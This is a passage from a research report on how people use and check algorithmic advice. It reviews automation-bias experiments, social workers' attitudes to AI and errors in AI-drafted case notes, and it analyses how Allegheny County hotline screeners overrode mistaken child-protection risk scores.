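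People favoured an algorithm's advice over another person's but still relied too much on their own judgement. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. By the researchers' standard, participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer outright and moved halfway towards the single person's. They moved only about a third of the way towards the algorithm's answer and about a quarter of the way towards the person's.

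### What reconciles the results

Differences in what each experiment asked people to choose between explain part of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. Both teams used the airline task, which allows a rough comparison of how people choose before they get any feedback.

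| Choice offered in the airline task | Source | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model or another participant's estimate | Logg and colleagues | 88% |
| Model or own estimate | Logg and colleagues | 66% |
| Model or own forecasts, after learning the model's average error, with no changes allowed | Dietvorst and colleagues | 47% |
| The same, with changes of up to 5 ranks allowed | Dietvorst and colleagues | 75% |

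The fall from 88 to 66 per cent reflects people's confidence in themselves, since the model was the same in both cases. The further fall to 47 per cent may be due to people learning that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. This second comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in payment and in the number of forecasts. Social workers are closest to the third row, because their alternative to the score is their own judgement and they know that the score is fallible.

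Responses to algorithmic advice also vary with expertise. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals discounted both, and gave advice about 0.6 standard deviations less weight overall than the online participants did. Experts who seem averse to algorithms may therefore be more generally reluctant to take advice. The professionals were also less accurate than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm, but this result rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

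The evidence on subjective tasks is more mixed. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, reviews studies in which people trusted algorithms less on matters of opinion or intuition and hesitated to delegate moral decisions to a machine. The attraction experiment doesn't fit this pattern. One possible explanation, relayed in Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, is that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. If so, social workers might be less averse to algorithms than patients or investors. But *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, especially when it offered a practical advantage.

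Recent experiments do not show that people generally dislike algorithms. Antoniou gave participants five answers to economics questions, told them the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots, and asked whether each was correct. Some questions had objective answers and others were matters of judgement. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans.

Antoniou also provides a useful model of where aversion could come from. In simplified notation, a person accepts an answer when:

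(1 − w)m + ws ≥ c

Here m is the person's belief about how good the source usually is, s is the evidence about this particular answer, and c is any discomfort with using that source. The weight w rises as the evidence gets more precise. Aversion to algorithms should fade with better evidence about each answer if it comes from thinking algorithms are less able (a low m), but it will persist if people simply dislike using them (a high c). In signal detection terms, changing m or c moves the criterion, while a more informative s raises sensitivity.

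Surveys of preferences show a similar split. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings divided about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many changed their minds in its favour, but many didn't. *Do People Like Algorithms?* found that at least a third of the people tested had a clear preference for one or the other that brief information didn't change. However, a stated preference is weak evidence of what someone would do with a risk score and two minutes to discuss a report.

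### Errors of omission and commission

Research on over-following distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a hotline team might pass over a worrying allegation because the score was low. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The team might investigate because of a high score even though the file showed that the only dangerous relative was in jail.

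Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known demonstration in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

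The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Students followed the wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, students with the aid did better than those without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7. On the measures from the previous section, students with the aid caught 47 per cent of its 12 failures and responded wrongly, or not at all, to about 6 per cent of its 88 correct prompts. The first rate is 8.3 times the second, just above the 7.3 needed for checking an aid with this error rate to improve on simply following it. Someone who followed the aid exactly would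 have got 88 events right, so the students' checking added less than one correct response per 100 events.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Pairs did no better than individuals. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors.

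This result is a warning for agencies that count a supervisor or a team as an extra safeguard, though the settings are only roughly comparable. The co-pilots were students who were also doing multiplication problems, whereas members of a Colorado screening team search different records and then talk to each other.

A third set of studies looked at why people make these errors. In 18 versions of a story, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. They learned how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. On average, they showed no bias towards the computer and usually chose the more reliable source. A version about a car, with 69 other students, gave the same average result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the other information, since the students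 weighed it sensibly when they were shown it.

If this also holds in child protection, a worker who sees the score before learning about the allegation and the family's history may never look for evidence that contradicts it. A team that hears about these first already has that evidence in mind when someone reads out the score.

### Workload, reliability and accountability

Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both largely through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The flight simulator created these conditions with a joystick task that never stopped. By this account, a screener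 on a busy morning might accept a bad score without especially trusting the tool, because the queue leaves too little attention for checking it.

The review describes experiments in which people monitored automation worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied. After a long run of correct outputs, checking rarely finds an error, so it makes sense for people to spend their attention elsewhere until the next failure. A more accurate tool can therefore make its overseer worse at catching errors and still be the better choice. Suppose an improved tool is wrong in 20 cases per 1,000 instead of 100, and the worker catches 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60 per cent. The number of missed errors falls from 40 to 16, but the families in those 16 cases have much less protection from human oversight than the agency may have promised them.

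Alberdi (2009) warns against using complacency as a catch-all explanation. Apparent laziness may come from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty. How people use computer help depends on the details of each case, their skills and the computer's design.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer of both kinds of error when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance did check the automation more. But they may have been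 more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that an agency can produce the same care by assigning responsibility.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. The national security professionals, by contrast, discounted good advice. Together, these findings suggest that experts can make either mistake, depending on the task and how they receive the advice.

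### Selective adherence and race

Most of these experiments treat all cases alike, but public agencies also have to worry about whether staff follow advice more readily for some groups than for others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence in the Netherlands. Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice when it fits a stereotype and resisting it when it doesn't.

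In their first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an equivalent one from a human expert when other sources gave warning signs. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. People more often followed advice that matched the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

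The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Like the earlier participants, they did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert, but this time selective adherence did not appear. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying on a discriminatory algorithm had wrongly accused parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have answered more carefully because they knew what a bad answer would look like.

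Finding no automation bias in this sense doesn't mean that people checked the advice well. The experiments compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, so a person who defers too much to both will show no difference.

A reasonable overall rate of catching errors can also mask selective adherence. Suppose a tool gives wrongly high scores to 100 families in each of two ethnic groups, and a screening team overrides 80 of these scores in one group and 40 in the other. The team catches 60 per cent of the errors overall, but 60 families in the second group face a needless investigation, compared with 20 in the first.

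In American experiments for *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Their response to the score also depended on the defendant's race, as it tended to move their predictions of risk up for black defendants and down for white defendants.

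The inability to judge a score's accuracy is a more basic problem for human oversight than unequal responses to scores. A manager can see unequal responses in an agency's statistics and act on them. But a person who can't tell when a score is wrong can base an override only on a general attitude to scores or to the person being scored.

Green and Chen later studied decisions as well as predictions in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports that a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk. In decisions about release before trial, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In decisions about government home loans, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave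 by 8.3 per cent. A child protection score could likewise help a team predict removal more accurately but make it less attentive to the harm an investigation does. However, participants in these experiments had no training or caseload and faced no real defendants.

### Over-reliance on language models

Unlike a risk score, which is a single number to accept or reject, a language model gives people fluent prose, often with reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

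In terms of the formula for joint errors, an explanation lowered both false overrides and the catch rate, as it would if it made people less ready to override. Sources and visible contradictions gave people evidence about the particular answer, which helped them reject it when it was wrong. The same applies to an AI-written case note. A polished summary of a family meeting gives a social worker a reason to accept it, while a link from each sentence to the recording lets them check it. But unlike a factual question, whose answer people can look up, a remark about a parent's mood may depend on what the social worker saw in the room.

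### Both tendencies in one person

A social worker who has little ability to tell good outputs from bad ones can both reject too much good advice (disuse) and accept too much bad advice (misuse). For example, someone who overrides 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 20 per cent of correct ones lets most errors through and also rejects a lot of good advice. A single scale from sceptics to believers cannot represent this, because it only describes how ready people are to accept advice, and changing that alone reduces one problem while increasing the other.

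Skitka's first experiment contains indirect evidence that distrust and over-following occur together. Students with the aid thought that it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they trusted it too little by the standard of calibrated trust. Yet all but one of them followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong. At most one student who underrated the aid, then, avoided over-following it. The evidence is indirect because underrating the aid is an opinion, and the experiment did not directly observe both misuse and disuse in one person. In the camouflaged soldier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, the same group of students showed both misuse and disuse.

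The tendencies to reject and to over-follow algorithmic advice can coexist because they arise at different moments. People form a view of a tool when they hear about it, see it fail or decide whether to adopt it, but they check its output, or don't, while doing other work.

Personal leanings still play some part. In the aircraft story, students showed no bias on average, but they fell into two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Closed-mindedness was the only personality measure that predicted the difference. More closed-minded students tended to follow the computer, with a modest correlation of 0.26. In *The effect of complacency potential on human operators monitoring* (2011), a measure of technology-related complacency had no effect.

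One result from the simulator suggests that wariness helps. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). This contrasts with Singh and colleagues' finding that more complacent people detected more failures. But the analysis included only 39 students, and they gave their estimates after the flights. Those who had checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so their wariness may have resulted from good checking rather than caused it.

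## What social workers think of AI and how they use it

The students in these experiments had no history with the aid they were checking, but social workers often do. Recent surveys and interviews suggest that social workers don't reject AI altogether, even after cases like the one in Illinois. Many use it, mostly for writing, and many, including some who use it, think it is bad for their profession.

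### Widespread use, mixed opinions

Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 US social workers between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*. They found that 63.5 per cent had used AI tools in their current job. The share reached 85 per cent in policy work and was 61 per cent in child welfare and family services. About 45 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, and 12 per cent used software made for human services.

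About a third of respondents used AI for letters and reports, 29 per cent for clinical documentation, and 12 per cent to come up with new interventions for clients. Only 4 per cent, or about 50 people, used predictive analytics to assess risk. Among those who rated predictive tools, 39 per cent found them very or extremely useful, compared with 71 per cent of those who rated documentation tools.

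These figures may not represent social workers as a whole. The researchers recruited through the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) and the US departments of defence and veterans affairs, so staff in military and federal services may be over-represented. Participation was voluntary, which tends to attract people with strong views. More than half worked in mental health, and probably few were hotline screeners who are shown risk scores. In the headline figure, someone who once asked ChatGPT for workshop ideas also counts the same as someone who drafts every case note with it.

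When asked whether AI is a negative development for social work, 44 per cent of respondents agreed, 32 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Even if every non-user agreed, about 40 users must have agreed too, and the real number is probably much higher. Social workers can therefore dislike AI without avoiding it, as the distinction between aversion and disuse implies.

The 407 respondents who added comments were even more critical. Borah and colleagues coded 202 passages as ethical concerns, 115 as general disdain for AI and 94 as general acceptance. Some people objected for reasons unrelated to casework, such as data centres' use of water and energy. Those who accepted AI usually did so for particular tasks, especially paperwork.

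Interviews in the UK had found a similar division a few months after ChatGPT's release. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews held in February and March 2023 with 13 people recruited through the British Association of Social Workers. All 13 opposed algorithmic decision systems, which include risk scores, but they were interested in AI that could reduce administration. Six wanted help finding services for families. One described how long it can take to find a counsellor who works with 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and accepts referrals from the right borough.

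Only five of the 13 were frontline workers, and four of those five had little experience of AI at work. Their opposition can't have come mainly from seeing a model make mistakes, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. They had used rigid, burdensome case management systems, and they distrusted managers who had overpromised on earlier technology. Showing such workers that a score is accurate would address only some of their objections.

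This division persists with language models. Borah and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Báez and colleagues in which clinical social workers valued the models' help with administration but worried about confidentiality, lost nuance and reduced empathy. Use has grown in the UK too. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports that thousands of social workers and managers there now use AI tools every day.

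### Which objections could help a worker find errors

Some of social workers' objections to AI could help more than others with checking a tool's output. Guerdan and colleagues' Oracle Test, which imagines a tool that is always right, is a useful way to start sorting them. An objection that would still apply to such a tool is an objection to using the tool, however good its output is.

| Objection | Would it stand against a tool that is always right? | What it could lead a worker to check in a particular case |
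|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Whether the output matches the other evidence |
| Missing context | Mostly not | Whether the worker knows a relevant fact that the tool lacked |
| Bias against families | In part | Whether the result reflects how closely agencies have watched the family, more than present danger |
| Liability for the tool's mistakes | No | Nothing in particular, though it may encourage checking in general |
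| Confidentiality | Yes | Whether the data should be in the tool, but not whether the output is right |
| Loss of discretion | Yes | Nothing |
| Harm to relationships | Yes | Nothing |

The objection that an algorithm lacks context is the one most likely to expose a wrong output, but only when the worker can say what is missing. One of Wassall and colleagues' interviewees said that an assessment draws on things that are hard to record, such as "the feel of when you go into a house". A worker who has visited a calm, well-kept home has a reason to doubt a high score for that family. The general belief that no algorithm can understand a family applies equally to every score, so it leads workers to override more often but not more accurately.

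Another interviewee said that some Bangladeshi families see outside care for a relative as a failure by the family. A worker who knows this can reconsider a recommendation for paid care, but only after finding out whether the particular family shares this view, since assuming that all Bangladeshi families do would be stereotyping.

Bias is mostly visible across many cases, though a worker may notice that one family's score is high because public agencies hold a lot of data about that family. The interviewees also worried that data collection was a form of surveillance, and a more accurate score would not address that concern.

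Worrying about liability gives workers a reason to check the tool's output, but it doesn't help them find the errors. The experiments on accountability found mixed effects even on how much people check. A worker who fears blame may also follow the tool because a decision that matches the score is easier to justify if a child is later harmed.

In the US survey, the most common concerns were ones that do little to help social workers detect errors in AI output. When asked about challenges in using AI, 47 per cent of respondents chose data privacy and security, and 41 per cent chose ethical concerns about relying on AI for decisions. Only 17 people, or 1.4 per cent, mentioned that AI could be incorrect or unreliable. The number is so low that they probably wrote this in instead of ticking a listed option, so it doesn't mean that the others trusted the output. Users who described looking up treatments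 and diagnostic criteria with AI often stressed the need to verify its answers.

Some sound objections to a tool do not help anyone find errors in its output. If a tool sends confidential records to a company that should not have them, the agency ought to stop using it, even if every summary is perfect. That decision belongs to system-level oversight. A worker who ignores the tool's output in some cases does not protect the data, because the tool already has it, and may lose useful information.

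Some survey respondents feared that relying on AI would weaken critical thinking and problem-solving. This concern falls between the two groups because it doesn't help social workers judge today's outputs, but if it is right, they will become less able to judge outputs in future. The survey could not test whether it is right.

### How errors enter a case record

British social workers spend most of their week on paperwork, which explains much of the appeal of AI drafting. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week. They spent 29 of those hours on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers.

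The Ada Lovelace Institute studied AI transcription in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* reports that the institute's interviewees described time savings, better relationships with the people they supported, and a better balance between work and home. Workers who welcome a tool and are short of time are more likely to accept its mistakes than to reject its good drafts, so misuse is a greater danger here than disuse.

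Many social workers treat drafting as administration and risk scoring as decision-making. But drafting also affects decisions, because managers, courts and later social workers rely on what the record contains. A worker who would never use software to decide whether a child is safe may still use it to draft case notes, letting it select which of a mother's remarks go into the file.

Errors can enter at several stages. The software turns speech into text, and it may get a word wrong or attribute a remark to the wrong person. A language model then selects from the transcript and rewrites it to fit a template. If a mother says that her brother talked about suicide ten years ago, the draft might say that she has suicidal thoughts, or it might leave out the date. The social worker reads the draft, edits it and saves it to the file under their own name.

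At that point the social worker can still notice the mistake because she was in the room, but her memory fades as she makes other visits. A colleague who takes over the case next year sees what looks like the observation of a professional who met the family. The sentence about suicide may lead to an extra assessment or appear in a court report. If another AI tool later summarises the whole file, it may repeat the sentence, and a reader could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

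An omission is harder to catch than an invention. A false sentence can strike a social worker as odd, but to notice a missing one, they have to recall the conversation and then compare the draft with it. Students in Skitka's flight simulator likewise missed many events that the automated aid failed to announce. Social workers could reduce this risk by jotting down the three or four most important points before opening the draft.

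Even a low error rate can matter over the life of a case. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and the author catches 80 per cent of them. Then 1 per cent of saved notes are seriously wrong. If errors occur independently, a file with 20 notes has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such note. If the author catches only half of the errors, the chance is 40 per cent.

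Some tools also add their own conclusions. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, councils and other organisations in England. Participants saw opportunities in record-keeping but were concerned about consent, the legal basis for using people's data, and what AI tools infer about people. An inference is harder to check than a quotation because it may not match anything anyone said. In a 2026 study by Karataş, cited by Borah and colleagues, a language model and human experts assessed children's statements about sexual abuse. The model agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other.

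### Errors that no single note reveals

An AI summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes a study in which researchers changed only the person's gender in case notes and compared the summaries that language models wrote. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women, and downplayed women's physical and mental health problems. Social workers use such summaries when they assess need, so a woman could receive less care than a man in the same condition.

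A careful social worker could easily miss this. If a summary calls a woman independent despite some difficulties, the social worker may well think the description is fair, and she never sees what the model would have written about a man. The researchers found the difference only because they could compare many pairs of summaries. Social workers can remove invented facts by checking each summary, but an agency has to test the model itself to find a consistent slant in tone.

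*Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, research that the regulator Social Work England commissioned in 2025, concluded that staff seem to have little awareness of the risk of bias in commercially available models. But even well-informed staff would lack the comparison, so training can't replace testing.

### Time saved and errors caught

The evidence on benefits is mostly about time saved. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in adult social care in Swindon cut administrative time by 63 per cent. Writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of 4. In Peterborough, an assistant called Hey Geraldine, built on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, answered more than 1,200 questions from staff. It saved about 15 minutes per question, or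 about 300 hours in total. The department gives no error rate for either tool.

In Swindon, the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents this as a saving, and it could be one if social workers no longer had to stop and take notes. But it also meant an hour less with the person being assessed. One of the people Wassall and colleagues interviewed feared that recording would discourage casual chat, in which families often mention things that turn out to matter. Two interviewees had strong reservations about transcription for reasons like this, and two others were strongly in favour. Even an accurate transcript of a shorter, more guarded conversation could lack the information the social worker most needed.

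How much time social workers save with AI depends on how carefully they check its output. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes checks that took from minutes to hours. In Swindon, AI drafting saved 2.5 hours per assessment. Replaying a 30-minute conversation in full would use up a fifth of that saving, and replaying a 90-minute one would use up 60 per cent. On these figures, social workers would have time to check thoroughly, provided that managers don't fill the whole 2.5 hours with new cases.

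An agency could measure the catch rate for drafts much as it could for scores. With the families' consent, reviewers would compare the recording, the AI draft and the saved note from a random sample of visits. This would show how many of the draft's errors the social worker corrected, and how many correct statements she deleted or made wrong. Measuring only the amount of editing would not be enough, because someone can rewrite half a draft for style and leave its one false sentence in place.

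The sample should include notes that social workers write without AI, because people forget things and notes typed up in the evening contain mistakes too. A social worker told Wassall and colleagues that words are also added to reports during authorisation so that they read well to managers. AI drafts could contain errors and still be better than the records they replace, but agencies will not find this out if they measure only time.

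People seem more willing to accept AI notes when they are told that a social worker has checked them. Meers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios. In the first, a social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool called Magic Notes summarised the meeting, and the social worker checked the summary in only one of them. The carers then judged, among other things, whether the process respected privacy and gave enough information for a fair decision. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, published slides reporting that people were quite happy with the AI notes if a human checked them and strongly disliked the unchecked version. But the carers didn't know how thorough the check was, and it could have been a two-minute skim.

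### Guidance and professional responsibility

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the UK government's first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. It is aimed mainly at local authorities and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. It covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The guidance is non-statutory, and the departments describe it as a foundation for further resources. Separate guidance for adult care providers had appeared in September.

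The new government guidance comes as much of the responsibility for AI transcripts has fallen on individual workers. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. At the launch of the guidance, Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, placed more of the responsibility on employers: "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use."

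Professional bodies generally hold the social worker responsible for the record. In slides on regulation, Blackmore (2026) argues that social workers are responsible for keeping their records accurate and for how they use AI, and also calls for governance by employers and at national level. Blackmore also reports that 86 per cent of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice. It is reasonable to hold a social worker responsible for an invented sentence in her own visit note, since she can recognise it, but less reasonable to hold her responsible for a slant that only a test of the model would reveal.

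Two thirds of respondents to the US survey said that guidelines on ethical use would help them, and 53 per cent wanted training. Of those who answered a question about workplace decisions, 42 per cent had no say in which AI tools their employer adopted. Borah and colleagues, who worked with NASW, recommend profession-wide guidance, more training and a larger role for social workers in choosing AI tools. Ontario's professional regulator, OCSWSSW, published advice in October 2026 after social workers contacted it with questions, according to its *Practice Notes* (2026).

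Regulators disagree about how detailed such guidance should be. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* records a discussion in which some participants wanted guidance that would prevent problems before they became disciplinary cases. Others thought prescriptive rules might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own decisions. This conflict seems avoidable for drafted records. At a minimum, a rule could require social workers to check names, dates and statements about risk against the recording before saving a note. They would still have to judge whether the note gave a fair account of the visit.

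## Overrides of a risk score in Allegheny County

To see what social workers do when a tool is wrong, researchers need records of real decisions as well as surveys of opinion. Allegheny County has unusually good records of this kind. For about 17 months after its risk score went live in August 2016, a software fault showed screeners wrong scores. Researchers later compared the staff's decisions with the scores that should have appeared.

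### How the tool works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool covers only part of the hotline's work. Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate reports of possible child abuse, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' (2024) summary of an outside evaluation, so screeners have no decision to make about those. The tool scores reports of a risk of harm. Most of these concern neglect, such as inadequate housing or poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. In that article, Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends the tool by arguing that nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

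The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. Its inputs included the demographic details, child welfare history, welfare benefits, criminal records and behavioural health treatment of everyone named in a report. One model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If one child had a placement score of 6 and a repeat-report score of 11, and a sibling had scores of 16 and 9, the screener saw a 16.

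The software flagged a report as a "mandatory screen-in" when any child's placement score was 18 or higher. A high repeat-report score did not trigger the flag. Staff could still screen out a flagged report, but only with a supervisor's approval and a documented reason. They did not need approval to investigate a family with a low score, so the rule only made it harder to override high placement scores.

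The county has since changed both the model and the rule. The version it introduced in November 2018 no longer used welfare benefits and partly accounted for the type of allegation. By April 2024, the software preselected an investigation if the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16. It preselected a screen-out if the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven. In both cases the screener saw a label, such as "high-risk protocol", instead of a number. Supervisors could override either default, and Allegheny County DHS says that they regularly did. A supervisor who accepts a wrong screen-out default may leave a child in danger without a visit, which the original rule could not cause.

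Oregon has withdrawn a similar tool, but in autumn 2026 the Allegheny County DHS web page still described the county's tool as supporting screeners and supervisors. The page is undated, so it is better evidence that the county has kept the tool than of which thresholds now apply. It describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, whereas the department's 2024 review says the tool predicts court-ordered removal from home. Screeners need to know which outcome the score refers to before they can judge whether it is wrong.

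### What staff did when the scores were wrong

Because of the software fault, some database queries about family histories returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes", so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Other mismatches arose because the facts of a case changed, for example when staff later identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

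In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores from corrected data. They also calculated scores this way for reports from the 19 months before the launch, when screeners had no score. They excluded families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate.

After the launch, the county investigated about the same share of reports as before, roughly 45 per cent, but a different mix of families. Staff screened in 71 per cent of the reports that should have had a flag according to the recalculated score, up from 58 per cent, and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk reports. Investigators, who never see the score, opened a new case after 21 per cent of investigations, up from 18 per cent.

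Staff did not always follow the flag. They screened in 66 per cent of the reports that displayed it and 57 per cent of the reports that displayed it by mistake.

The results were more striking for scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited and for 15 per cent of the others. Among reports that should have had a flag, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

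De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons the fault did so little damage. Screeners could still see the correct history in the county's data system, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Allegheny County DHS reads the results as a sign that staff find the score helpful without relying on it too much.

### Correcting a score or ignoring it

The same pattern could appear if staff ignored the score. Suppose the software shows a score of 12 for two families. The score is correct for the first family, but the second should have a 17 because the software missed several earlier reports. A screener who never looks at the score reads both histories and recommends investigating the second family. In the data she seems to have caught the error, but she didn't know about it and would have made the same recommendation whatever score was displayed.

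The table compares the main findings with two accounts of what staff were doing. It includes results from a longer 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which has more detailed statistics on 10,946 reports from after the launch.

| Finding | Would it occur if staff ignored the score and read the records? | Would it occur if staff used the score but caught its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions matched the recalculated score better than the displayed one | Yes | Yes |
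| Reports that should have had a flag were equally likely to lead to an investigation with or without it | Yes | Yes |
| Investigations of such reports became more common after the launch | Only if something else changed at the same time | Yes |
| Wrongly flagged reports led to investigations more often than similar reports without a flag | No | No |

The increase after the launch is the main evidence that staff didn't ignore the tool. If they had, their decisions should have related to the recalculated score in the same way before and after August 2016. The researchers also found that decisions followed almost the same pattern in 2015 as in the first seven months of 2016, so the change does not look like the continuation of an earlier trend. New recruits can't account for the change either, because it also appeared among staff who had handled at least 500 reports before the launch and at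 least 500 after it.

These checks cannot rule out another change that coincided with the launch. The tool's arrival may also have had an effect that didn't depend on the score displayed. Staff might have read family history more closely in every case after learning that the county now considered it important. The 2022 version raises a similar possibility, citing Green and Chen's finding that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk.

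Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69 per cent) did not display one, but staff investigated these about as often as the reports that did. The flag therefore cannot be the main reason for the increase. The displayed score could still have contributed, because it was usually fairly high even when the flag was missing.

The 2022 version also looks separately at the seven screeners who handled the most reports, and they differed from one another. Three were already making decisions that closely followed the information in the score before it was introduced, and this hardly changed afterward. The decisions of the other four moved closer to the score. An average of all seven could easily suggest that the whole team used the score and corrected it, when some screeners were mostly relying on their own judgment and others were responding to the score.

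The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker and less reassuring. In the 2022 data, only 41 reports mistakenly displayed a flag. If the earlier 57 per cent figure comes from a similar number of reports, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66 per cent could be due to chance. Staff also seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar families without a flag. The estimated odds were about 2.4 times as high, but this did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. When staff investigated, they were less likely than usual to find a reason to open a case. The researchers call this a hint of automation bias.

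These two results are compatible, since staff may have resisted mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still have investigated some families because of a mistaken one.

Outside the highest range, staff did not clearly resist scores that were too high. If screeners relied only on the records, they should investigate families with an inflated score of 13 less often than families whose 13 is correct. The 2020 data show no marked difference. The displayed score may have influenced staff, or the errors may have been too small to matter.

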